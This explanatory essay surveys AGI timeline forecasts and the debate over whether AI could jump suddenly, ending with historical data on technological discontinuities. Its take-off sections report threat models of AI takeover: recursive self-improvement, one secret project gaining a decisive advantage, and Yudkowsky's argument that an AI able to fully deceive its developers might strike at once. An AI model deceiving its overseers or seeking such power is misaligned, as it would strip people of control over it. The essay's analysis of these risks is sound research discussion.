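The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes about 60 "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on geopolitics. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

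The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen by then, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Leaving out the condition makes AGI seem closer than the panel thinks. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the experts' forecast rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions needn't come from the same people.

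Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later than they do now. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed. The 2026 figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047, although the definition and judges differ.

Another of the panel's questions is closer to the definition of transformative AI. It uses a scale that the statistician Nate Silver invented to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. The experts' forecasts for AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap like this if AI could transform the world before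 it met such a demanding definition of AGI.

The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. In 2025 the institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that carried million-dollar prizes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave it a chance of around 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

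Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expect earlier dates. In June 2026, their median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was June 2028. Later that year it was September 2027, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the first general AI, the median was November 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

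Metaculus and the panel give different forecasts partly because they define AGI differently. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metaculus requires a single system to pass a Turing test, show robotic abilities and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. A system could do all this and still be unable to replace most office workers. But the panel's definition leaves out robotics, so it isn't harder to meet in every respect. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in questions about it.

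The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an earlier Metaculus median, about 25 years sooner than the early 2020 median. The later forecasts put the same kind of milestone in 2027 or 2028. An error of a year or two is small for a forecast like this, and much smaller than the change in opinion since 2020.

Some specialists expect dramatic effects much sooner. Zvi reports that Christiano, who proposed the best-known test for a slow take-off, said in November 2026 that AI might take over within six to twelve months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It concluded that none of the forecasts was especially reliable, so they can't rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

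### Forecasts from base rates

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to estimate the chance of AGI without looking at what AI could do. He started from how long people had been trying to build it. Under Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in all n attempts so far, the chance that it happens on the next is 1/(n + 2).

The rule works badly for AGI if each year since 1956, when the field got its name, counts as an attempt. It would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the initial chance of one half with a number p, chosen by looking at how often other ambitious research efforts succeed. After n failures, his version gives:

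chance of success on the next attempt = 1 / (1/p + n)

chance of success within the next m attempts = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

His central value for p was 1/300. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so n was 64. A forecast to 2036 covers another 16 years, so m was 16. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%. Setting p at 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 9%.

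Davidson also tried counting attempts by growth in research effort and computation, so that a year of rapid growth contained many attempts. Including these versions raised his central estimate to 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

The obvious objection is that this method ignores visible progress. If each year counts as one attempt to build AGI, the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/364 at the start of 2021 and would be 1/370 after six more years without it. The years that produced GPT-4 and everything after it would count only as further failures, making AGI look slightly less likely, while most people would take that progress as a sign that AGI had become more likely.

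Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to combine with other evidence. It helps rebut the claim that AGI is so unprecedented that its probability must be practically zero, since decades of failure aren't enough to justify a probability that low. But a forecaster with good evidence about current systems should give the base rate little weight, because METR's measurements alone are much more informative than the number of years since 1956.

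### Predictions before modern AI

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That deadline passed more than forty years ago, and machines still can't, though they may eventually. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

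In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. The predictions that had already failed also resembled the ones whose dates were still to come.

This is a good reason to distrust a round figure like "twenty years" from one person. But the collection probably contains too many early dates, because someone who expects AI in two centuries has little reason to announce it. Surveys reduce that problem by asking people who wouldn't otherwise have published a forecast.

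The 2024 survey's date was 18 years away, within the range Armstrong and Sotala considered suspicious. But researchers haven't always said "about twenty years"; in 2016 their answer was 45. The drop suggests that they were responding to something, most likely the improvement in language models, though it doesn't show that they changed their forecasts by the right amount.

### Errors about test results

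In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest with cash prizes for forecasting AI test scores. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

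They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, expecting a top score of 57% when the actual one was 67.5%. But they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures altered to fool them, so they hadn't assumed that all of AI would advance slowly. Their worst error was about mathematical reasoning.

The same kind of error appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts on the subject 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Unlikely events do sometimes happen, so one surprise can't show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong in general. Together with the MATH result, though, it suggests that people with a good record in geopolitics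 had no special advantage in forecasting AI.

The institute's 2026 panel was too cautious again. Asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from about three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or ten months even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months. For the experts' date to be right, progress had to slow abruptly. By the autumn, OpenAI's 80% horizon on METR's scale was nearly nine hours, according to the figures Naam uses.

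By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress in 2025, but argues that this gives the group as a whole little reason to change its beliefs. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. The overestimate therefore counts more against people who expect high-level machine intelligence soon.

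Some public predictions for 2025 were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of them and gives a mostly false rating to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during the year, but none did. Bold claims are more likely to end up in a collection like this, so it is weak evidence of how often forecasters in general expect too much.

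### Errors about effects on the world

An accurate forecast of test scores may still lead to a bad forecast of transformative AI. Epoch AI points out that people can expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive late either because they expect slow progress on tests or because they doubt that we can learn much about it from tests. It describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. If Mechanize is right, rapid progress on tests need not make its forecast much earlier.

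Cotra's predictions for 2025 illustrate the difference. When she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test results and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She notes that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom, since people often expect AI to do better on tests than in real use. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a company may pay for AI it hasn't yet learned to use, but training a model for a particular test inflates its score more easily than its revenue.

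Forecasters have also overestimated AI's effects. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 anticipated much of the rise of chatbots, but AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The AI Futures Project later overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The group says it made that estimate before METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

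Developers misjudged how much AI helped them, so forecasts that rely on developers' impressions need a wide margin of error. The problem persists. A commenter on the group's work notes that users of a 2026 model reported speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities that year had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, developments that the scenario fits into a year would take about eighteen months. The group later revised the figure to closer to 75%, which shortens this to about sixteen months.

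*AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving by early 2028, 33 months after publication. Stretching the whole scenario to match the graded pace of progress so far would move that to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or to the end of 2028 at 75%. This correction is crude because most of the scenario's progress comes late, once AI is doing much of the research. A slow first year shows that the scenario's starting speed was too high, but it is weaker evidence about how much progress will accelerate later.

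The average also hides errors in opposite directions. The group overestimated AI's help with programming, but one of the graders says in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The financial predictions still scored only 80%, because the score averaged revenue with company valuations, which had lagged. As with Cotra's predictions, AI brought in more money than expected despite slower progress on other measures.

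The group published another forecast in August 2026. By then it was also using revenue and AI's speed-up of programming to predict when an automated coder would arrive, partly because nobody knew what time horizon such a system would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said their dates had become slightly earlier and that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

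Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If METR's estimate is right, forecasters who had expected too much progress in 2025 had become too cautious about 2026.

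## Arguments that AI could jump suddenly, and the replies

Most forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate some trend. If AI instead improves in one large jump, the trend will be little use as a warning, and nobody will get to practise on a slightly weaker system first.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. *The intelligence explosion* quotes his conclusion that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

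The modern debate began in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued the question in a long series of blog posts. Those posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion. Hanson expected AI to arrive as industry did, through many inventions over decades. Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky directly in 2021.

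The two camps agree that change will be extremely rapid once AI exceeds people. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that, some time in the next few centuries, the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade and may then double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that Christiano's gradual take-off is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano also gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance. Hanson and Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky is mostly about what happens before AI exceeds people.

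### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano argues that a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the AI itself, and would have almost as large an effect. Suppose a company could take over the world with an AI that costs $100 billion to train. Six months earlier, a rival could probably have spent $50 billion on a less powerful one that transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Many well-funded companies are looking for such opportunities, so one is likely to take this one.

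Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 2008 he asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until it can take over most industries. He thought the nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became remarkably productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

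AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump. It noted that jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate are rare in any technology, and found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it described the question as open.

Yudkowsky thinks this proves much less than it seems to. He grants that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

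Those examples are weaker than they look, because people could already buy books and send money by other means. Amazon's sales can leap while total retail sales hardly change. But steady overall progress would be little comfort if a single AI system could take over the world. The dispute is therefore about whether some feature of AI could make one system far more capable than everything else in use.

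### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden jump is our own species. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, roughly estimates that the number of neurons about quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If AI is similar, a developer might get modest gains from enlarging its models several times, and then an overwhelming gain from a similar enlargement.

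The step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's seventy-year history is about one year. The essay calls this comparison very forced. But if AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, that would be a fast take-off by Christiano's test, because an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities couldn't double world output.

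Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and breeding, not for skill with technology, and a slightly more inventive chimpanzee may have been little better at either. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far more inventive could therefore go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to create a sales department. Its sales would leap once it hired salespeople. But few companies are so careless, and AI developers search hard for easy ways to make their products more useful.

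Yudkowsky thinks the reply misses what is remarkable about humans. Evolution didn't select them for nuclear engineering either, yet brains shaped by chipping flint and outwitting rivals can build reactors. A small change in design can evidently open up a huge range of abilities at once. In his 2013 technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he treated human evolution as evidence of the minimum extra ability that a given amount of further improvement can produce.

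Both men can accept that such changes exist. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* says what matters is whether AI developers would fail to find them. Developers have a better chance than evolution did, since they can test a model for any ability they like. But they first train language models to predict text, and many of the useful abilities appear as by-products, which is closer to how evolution produced engineers than Christiano's reply suggests.

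Another doubt, raised by AI Impacts, is that humans may owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to language, which lets each generation build on what others have learned. In that case the jump came from sharing knowledge, and AI models start out with much of what humans have written down.

Some people make the same argument from differences between humans. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was far better at science than most people. Christiano thinks his reply works here too, though less well, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware makes the difference, developers would probably buy it long before AI reached human level, because it is a cheap improvement.

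The chimpanzee argument shows that abilities can jump when the process producing them is not selecting for them. It is weak evidence about an industry that spends heavily on looking for those abilities.

### One missing insight

A discovery could also cause a jump. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence may have a secret that somebody has to find, as the aeroplane did. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think the secret could be simple, such as how quickly evolution arrived at it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a version in which everything else is in place but one key idea eludes programmers for years. The AI that finally includes that idea might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

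Single ideas sometimes bring enormous gains in computing. A program that compares every item in a list with every other needs a trillion steps for a million items. A method whose steps grow in proportion to n log n for n items needs about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay suggested that AI researchers might be using the slow kind of method on some crucial problem. Christiano replied that even one past case with significant economic impact would make him more sympathetic to a fast take-off. The reader could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field. A better answer might have been the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, which made it practical to analyse signals that had taken too much computation to process. But such gains get rarer as a field matures, because a method that is already close to the best possible can't be made 50,000 times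 faster.

Hanson doubts that there is a secret to intelligence. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one overall design do hugely better than other reasonable ones. He compares people who fear a sudden superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might then picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

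Hanson's nine years ended in the 1990s, before deep learning. One general method can now be used to write programs, translate and solve mathematics problems, which weakens his argument that each ability needs its own carefully made parts. Yudkowsky also cites the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a single idea that was key to predicting text. But general methods don't necessarily bring sudden jumps. Language models have needed huge amounts of computation and many rounds of refinement to reach their present abilities, much as Hanson would expect.

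*Foom & Doom 1* gives a newer version of the argument, in which the missing insight lies outside language models. Present models can do some parts of founding and running a company, but they need people to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. Humans can build businesses without that kind of outside help. The essay predicts that some other kind of AI will be able to do so too, and that very little research will separate its first impressive results from superintelligence.

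The longer the tasks that language models can complete, the weaker the essay's comparison of them to people who need angels. METR's finding that the best models can do about a week's work on its tasks counts against the essay's view, though those tasks are tidier than running a company. Progress in language models would also make the jump to a new design smaller, since the new design would have to outdo the models already in use. But neither that progress nor any trend line can rule out a better design.

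### Useless until the last part works

Steady technical progress can have sudden effects if a technology isn't useful until its last part is in place. AI Impacts gives the example of a boat that gets a little better each year, until one year it can reach the next island. Brain emulation may be like this. Even Hanson finds a sudden gain plausible there, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

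Yudkowsky thinks powerful AI has several such thresholds, including one at which it can deceive its developers completely. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act at once. A small increase in ability might therefore take people from seeing no sign of trouble to facing a catastrophe.

He also expects laws and habits to block most uses of weaker AI. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes months, and an AI that can drive doesn't add to output until governments allow it on the roads. So even if AI improved smoothly, it might have no large effect on the economy until it became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

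AI Impacts has an economic reply to the general argument. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second, and one that reached 500 would be a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. Speed would jump, but the gun would sell at a far higher price, so value for money would rise only a little. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

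This reply works only if people can foresee the threshold and spend money to reach it. Nobody would invest in getting an AI past the point where it can deceive everyone, and a developer might not know that the point existed. AI Impacts also acknowledges that the reply is a theory with little evidence behind it.

A related argument is that AI's effects could jump because its skills are uneven. To replace a driver, a car must be good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle accidents could then fall suddenly when such cars took over. Similarly, an AI good enough to replace a scientist might be thousands of times faster at reading. The reply is that people can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own before it replaces them, as drivers do with satellite navigation, so the gains come more gradually. But some strengths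 can't be combined this way, such as a computer's quick reactions, which don't help a driver who still has to steer.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to the moment when AI no longer needs people. He expects human help to be only slightly useful by then, so removing it would change little. Yudkowsky replies that this isn't how cars replaced horses, or how computers overtook people at Go. In AI research, it matters whether the last human tasks take up much of the time. If people still do a tenth of the work and everything else is nearly instant, removing them eliminates almost all of the delay.

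The ease of copying AI is a weaker reason to expect a jump. Once one human-level AI exists, its developer can run many copies, especially if there is a hardware overhang. But any software can be copied. A better audio player, for example, spreads to millions of machines and replaces a slightly worse player on each. AI Impacts concludes that copying could magnify a jump with another cause but couldn't start one.

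### Going critical

Another reason to expect a jump is Good's argument that AI might begin to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. A tiny change in the pile can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Suppose a million atoms split in the first round. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, only about 45 atoms will split in the ten-thousandth round. If each causes 1.001, about 22 billion will.

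In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the speed of self-improvement into a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each bit of improvement takes. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and each point of improvement takes 10 units, so the AI gains 10 points a year. Now suppose the AI helps with the work, and each point it gains adds one unit to the yearly effort. Once it has gained 100 points, it contributes as much as the humans do, and the total of 200 units improves it by 20 points a year. Bostrom calls this moment the crossover, since the AI does most of the work from then on.

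What happens next depends on recalcitrance. The table shows how long each doubling of total effort would take if recalcitrance halved, stayed the same or doubled each time.

| Total effort | Recalcitrance halves | Recalcitrance stays the same | Recalcitrance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 200 to 400 | 2.5 years | 7 years | 20 years |
| 400 to 800 | 1.25 years | 7 years | 40 years |

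The AI improves itself in all three cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought a take-off lasting years or less was more likely than a slower one. One reason he expected low recalcitrance was that an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people have written. Today's language models have already learned from much of that text, so this gain may be largely in the past.

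Yudkowsky's 2013 report makes the case for faster effort by recounting a partly imagined argument with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to consider minds running a million times as fast as a human's. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. The old trend depended on human designers, so it can't be used to predict what happens when something much faster replaces them.

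Christiano agrees that AI will speed up its own development, and he expects this to lead to runaway growth. He denies that the growth must begin with a jump, because he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is very good at it. Yudkowsky replies that "before" could mean a month or an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being poor at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI.

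In their 2021 exchange, Christiano replied that AI should overtake people as a source of progress when it is improving at roughly the speed people manage, which he put at about a year per doubling. He saw no reason for this to wait until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. If human researchers contribute 100 units of progress a year, and AI contributes 25 in the first year and its contribution doubles annually, total progress is 125 units in the first year, then 150, 200 and 300. Progress speeds up considerably, but there is no jump when AI passes the human contribution. Christiano thought later doublings might take six months and then three, so progress could still become very fast after a gradual start.

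The nuclear comparison is also flawed, because neutrons that escape from a pile are lost, whereas an AI that stops improving keeps its gains. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that any AI able to go on improving itself is "critical" in some sense, even if each step takes years. AI Impacts adds that self-reinforcing loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. Whether AI self-improvement would do so is an empirical question that depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

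Events favour Christiano on the narrower question of whether a mediocre stage comes first. In 2021 he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. METR's time horizons have since risen from minutes to days over several years. If METR's report on Anthropic is right, AI is also already making AI research substantially faster. Yudkowsky could say that none of this is the kind of self-improvement he had in mind, and that the real threshold is still ahead. That may be true, but the gap between AI that helps a little and AI that does the whole job has already lasted longer than "an hour".

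### One project far ahead in secret

For a single AI to take over the world, its owners would have to get far ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of how this is supposed to happen: a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big improvement in its AI's design, and the team and its AI together then improve very quickly.

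Hanson objects that the rest of the world is trying to innovate too. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that should help everyone who has the software. Bostrom's diagram of a take-off shows one system rising past a flat line representing the abilities of all humanity. Hanson points out that the line can stay flat only if everybody else's tools stop improving and the project building the system shares nothing. Such a project couldn't sell anything either, so it would give up income that would help it grow.

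In 2008 Robin Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead. The gap should be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It should be smaller if competitors can copy one another, use common standards or need supplies from one another, since the winner's gains then also go to the rivals that supply it. He thinks the winners in farming and industry had smaller leads than the winner at the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse, didn't. The mouse helped programmers work, but it didn't improve the brains they used to design new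 tools.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains why a lead, measured in time, might shrink even if progress speeds up. (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.) Suppose a project is 300 ideas ahead of its rival and new ideas arrive at 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. AI then speeds progress up to 1,000 ideas a year. The leader finds 100 of these itself and gets the other 900 from public research. After a year it is at most 400 ideas ahead, but its rival can now pick up 900 public ideas a year, so the lead is only about five months.

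The result depends on how much research is public. If the leader found half of the ideas itself, it could be 800 ideas ahead after a year, and a rival relying on the other half, 500 a year, would be 19 months behind. The gap would then grow by another year every year. AI companies now publish less, and they can use their best models before anyone else. Both make this route more plausible than it was when Hanson described it, although ideas still spread when staff change jobs and rivals study one another's products.

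Yudkowsky's examples of one group pulling ahead come mostly from the AI laboratory DeepMind, whose AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 surprised specialists in Go and protein folding. Christiano says such surprises happen where few people have invested much. Going from a lone programmer to a large, well-funded team can produce a sudden improvement, but only until everyone has such a team. He expected companies to be spending so much on AI before it became transformative that hardly any such gaps would remain.

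In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson puts the chance of a disaster by this route at much less than one per cent. He argues that three things are each rare, so all three together should be rarer still: very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. They may not be independent, though, because a company that found a very powerful and general improvement would have an unusually strong reason to hide it. The disaster also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so Hanson's figure shouldn't be read as his probability of a sudden take-off.

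### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 exchange looking for a prediction on which they disagreed. They had difficulty finding one because both expected fairly steady progress for some years, which Yudkowsky thought would continue until a sudden catastrophe. The debate moved some readers towards Yudkowsky's view. On Metaculus, the probability of a slow take-off by Christiano's test fell by about 4%, to 69%. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7.

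Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed to forecast whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

Neither man thought a gold medal likely, so the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much. If Christiano's figure was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should then favour Yudkowsky's by two to one, and someone who had given it a one-in-three chance, as Christiano did for a fast take-off, should move to even odds. Even these shifts are too large, because they assume that each man's odds followed from his view of take-off,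 and either could have misjudged how hard the Olympiad was for AI.

The bet was also about how soon AI would reach gold, not just how suddenly. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system had earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. A weaker version had therefore come first, as Christiano would expect, but the whole sequence happened sooner than he thought likely.

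## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how technology usually advances. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which ran until 2020, looked for evidence in the history of ships, bridges, bombs, books and other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress on the previous trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

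### Choosing trends and measuring jumps

The team collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, a cash bounty, and image searches for graphs with a sudden rise. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could use the pounds cleaned per worker per day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. The published results cover 21 case studies and 38 trends, though Grace's introduction gives 37.

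For each new record, the researchers decided whether earlier progress looked linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year), and how far back the trend went. They calculated how many years it would have taken to reach the new record at the old rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. A measure that stalls for a century and then returns exactly to its old trend hasn't jumped by this definition.

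The temperature record for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, is a good example of a jump ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the highest temperature at which any material superconducts, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The record rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO reached 93 K.

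years of progress = (93 − 35) / 0.41 = 141

size of jump = 141 − 1 = 140 years

This figure depends on treating the earlier trend as a straight line. If the record had instead been growing by a constant percentage, the same discovery would have been only about 33 years ahead of trend.

The team called a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a bigger one "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record lay well outside any plausible continuation of the trend. A few scattered early records can fit many curves, so a jump from them usually isn't robust.

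### What the search found

Sixty-three events produced a jump of at least ten years on some measure, and ten of them produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
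| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by artificial means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 |
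| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBCO superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 jet (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). The other 48 also departed from trends, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to be very surprising.

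Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Twenty had a jump of some kind.

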